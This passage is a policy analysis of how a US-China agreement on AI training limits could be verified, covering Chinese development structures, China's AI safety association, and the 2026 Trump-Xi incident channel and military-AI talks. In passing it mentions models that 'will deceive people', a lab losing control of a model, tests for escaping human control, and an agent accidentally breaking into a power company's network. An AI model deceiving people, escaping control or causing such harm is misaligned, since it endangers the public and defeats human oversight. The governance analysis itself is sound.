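- access for checking what happens at those sites

Some agreements need only one or two of these. An incident hotline needs an official at each end who can quickly find out what has happened. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions needs a leader the army obeys, though other countries could not easily check whether the promise was kept.

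A limit on training needs all four. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow a training run above a certain size unless it notifies the other and tests the model for dangerous abilities during training. How hard it would be for China to comply depends on who does the training.

### Many private developers under licence

If eight Chinese companies could afford a training run of that size, the government could sign an agreement on behalf of all of them, but it would then have to turn its promise into a domestic rule. China's licensing system mainly covers products offered to the public, so the government would need a new permit for training, with a size limit, an agency in charge and penalties. City governments might protect their favourite companies from that agency. A company might also split one large run between several data centres and report each part as a separate,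 smaller run.

If each of the eight companies had a 95% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all eight complied would be about 66%. A foreign government that discovered a violation would struggle to tell whether the Chinese government had broken the agreement or a company had deceived it.

These companies are easier to watch because they publish papers, look for customers and investors abroad, and lose staff to each other. Many also release their models, which foreign governments can test without China's help. If eight companies each had two large data centres, there would be 16 sites to watch, but outsiders would know roughly what most of them were for.

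When Chinese companies rented chips abroad, the host country could monitor their training without China's permission. After the American restrictions of November 2026, more frontier training will probably take place inside China, where other governments can see less of it.

### One state-led project

In a state-led project, the government that signs the agreement also decides when training starts and stops, so it doesn't need a permit system or fines. The Politburo can pause a run by giving an order to the project's managers. Monitors would also have only one or two very large sites to watch.

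But outsiders would lose most of their other information, because the project would have no foreign customers and would probably release few models. Satellite images might show that a data centre was using a lot of power, but not whether it was training a new model or running an old one. To find out, other countries would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building, and Beijing would have to allow this.

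Chinese agencies would also have little reason to expose a violation by a state project, because doing so would embarrass their own superiors, whereas catching a private company cheating is part of a regulator's job. A state-led project is therefore easier to bind by agreement only because Beijing would be able to keep its promise, and it might still choose not to.

Inspectors would get the least access if the army ran the project. If they tested the model's hacking ability, they would learn what China could do in a war, so even a government that was keeping the agreement would have good reason to refuse them. Arms control has handled a similar problem by limiting what inspectors see. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could cover its warheads while the other side's inspectors counted them. Inspectors could count AI chips in the same way, but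 they wouldn't learn from the count what the army was training on them.

| Need | Many private developers | One civilian state-led project | One project held by the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to sign | Central government | Central government | In practice Xi, who chairs the body that commands the army |
| Power to bind | Needs a new rule on training and enforcement against every company | A direct order | A direct order |
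| Sites to watch | Perhaps a dozen or more | One or a few | One or a few, on closed bases |
| Access for checking | Much is already public, and company inspections seem possible | Little is public, and inspectors need the state's consent | Very little without exposing military secrets |

The Chinese state is more likely to tighten its control of AI development gradually than to take over suddenly, and gradual tightening might suit an agreement better than either full state control or very little. If Beijing required permits for large training runs but let companies go on publishing and selling, it would know about every declared run, and outsiders could still see much of what the companies were doing. Secrecy matters more for checking an agreement than who is formally in charge.

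### What China has proposed

China has called for international rules on AI for several years. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on very advanced AI, collects many of the statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China's foreign ministry supported discussions within the United Nations on setting up an international institution to govern AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The next month, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described many AI risks as international and called for cooperation on them.

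In July 2025 China's foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, renewing the call for a widely recognised safety framework. That month the premier, Li Qiang, called at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for a global framework "as soon as possible". China also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Xi has since proposed that the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, share an open-source AI community and a cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

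These proposals mix safety with development, and some would help Chinese companies. A shared open-source platform for BRICS countries, for instance, would probably bring Chinese models many new users. None of the proposals includes an offer by China to accept limits on its own developers.

Some officials have nevertheless spoken plainly about extreme risks. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science commission, warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition" between countries. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", including monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

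Leading Chinese scientists have given stronger warnings. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

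MIRI selected these statements to encourage negotiations, so they don't show how common such views are in China. The scientists' remarks are still good evidence of personal concern, because they are specific and some are embarrassing for a government that is promoting AI. The officials' remarks are harder to interpret, since nearly all come from speeches to foreign audiences.

### China's AI safety association

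Several of these scientists belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its leaders describe as China's version of the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It held its launch event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed account of the association, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

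The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Besides Yao, its prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

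The British and American institutes test advanced models made in their own countries, while CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It showed few signs in 2025 of taking on domestic testing. Some of its members do run their own tests, on subjects as varied as harm to China's national image and whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

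This limits what the association could do for an agreement. Its experts could help define what counts as a dangerous ability or compare test methods with foreign colleagues, and they know people in government. But they can't sign for China or stop a training run, and without a legal right to test DeepSeek's models, they couldn't assure Washington that those models were safe. If Beijing wanted a body to carry out its side of an agreement, it could give CnAISDA these powers or choose one of the association's members instead.

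Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu joined an international set at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments from a Chinese industry alliance that December, covering testing and risk management. Officials could use these commitments as a basis for binding rules, but because they are voluntary, a company can weaken or skip a test it finds inconvenient.

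### The dialogue with Washington

China and the United States began discussing AI in their trade talks in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, while the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry called these talks the countries' first dialogue on AI (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

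Trump and Xi approved the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Chinese statements continued to call it AI.

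Two months later, the channel was still mostly an intention. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash.

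The Chinese state's role would affect how well the channel worked. Suppose an AI agent from Moonshot, a private company, accidentally broke into an American power company's network. Moonshot would have to notice and tell Beijing before Beijing could warn Washington, and the company might delay for fear of punishment. If the agent belonged to a state-led project, Beijing could find out sooner, but Washington would have more reason to suspect a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not an attack.

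Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. A Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is also broader and vaguer. It says Xi called for both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but it contains no specific promise about the military.

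TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which military actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise to keep humans in charge resembles what the Chinese army already says about its commanders, so Xi gave up little by making it. It is slightly broader than his agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

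The meeting in Shenzhen doesn't seem to have been the promised second round of the dialogue. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin, still described the round as due in November. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November, but by 3 December there was no public report of it. The officials may have met without announcing it or postponed the round. UDN also describes the original deadline as the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December.

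### What the two sides want from the talks

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted to prevent misunderstandings and exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These aims require very little of either government, since two countries can compare testing methods without showing each other their models.

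Some Chinese ideas are more demanding. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations and lists three possible aims. The two countries could agree on what counts as a serious risk, bring more countries into the discussion, and set rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and consequences for a government that fails to report. Those consequences would make the channel much more than a hotline, but the post is not an official offer.

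Abiri suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would bring the talks much closer to domestic regulation. Beijing may be better placed than Washington to accept such requirements, because China already makes companies pass political tests before they launch a chatbot and could add tests for dangerous abilities to that procedure. Trump, however, told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

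Each government has also put an economic official in charge of the dialogue. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China, has the rank to coordinate ministries, but neither he nor Bessent has authority over his country's armed forces. If the talks move on to military AI, both countries will need to bring in people who do.

China has also kept other channels open. In September its foreign ministry said the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance alongside its talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 25 November, China and the Netherlands jointly supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*.

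Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His view fits the record of the talks so far and doesn't conflict with the Council on Foreign Relations' survey, which covered only who would drive a binding framework if one emerged.

### Real concern or cheap diplomacy?

One reading of this record is that Chinese leaders are worried about AI and want help controlling it. Xi has mentioned loss of control, and the scientists who warn about it have access to the government. By supporting CnAISDA, Beijing also showed that it would discuss frontier risks outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers.

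The other reading is that Beijing wants a say in international rules and a reputation for responsibility, and can get both without slowing its own companies. China is behind the United States at the frontier, so rules that slowed the leader would help China catch up. Its calls for shared technology also appeal to poorer countries. While Washington rejects global rules, Beijing can propose them with little risk of having to obey them.

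Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophes, but that the government probably supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions. That seems the best explanation of the record up to 2025. Xi's remarks in 2026 make it somewhat more likely that the government is also concerned about catastrophes, but a leader who cared only about China's reputation could have said the same things.

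Beijing would give the clearest evidence of which reading is right if it required independent tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and then delayed a leading Chinese model that failed. China would lose money and time in its competition with the United States as a result. The evidence would be stronger if the tests also covered models that companies use only internally, and if foreign experts could examine the methods. Testing only for cyber attack abilities would be less informative, because Beijing might want that just to protect its own networks. More speeches, summits and hotlines won't settle the question, since they are expected under both readings.

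Suppose an observer thinks the two readings are equally likely, and that a worried government would have a 60% chance of taking such a step within three years and an unworried one a 10% chance. If Beijing took the step, she should raise her probability of real concern from 50% to about 86%. If three years passed without it, she should lower the probability only to about 31%, because even a worried government might hold back for fear of falling further behind.

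The incident channel could provide a similar test. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing told Washington before American intelligence found out, Beijing would be accepting embarrassment, and perhaps new restrictions, to reduce a shared danger. Reporting an accident that everyone had already noticed would be a much weaker test.
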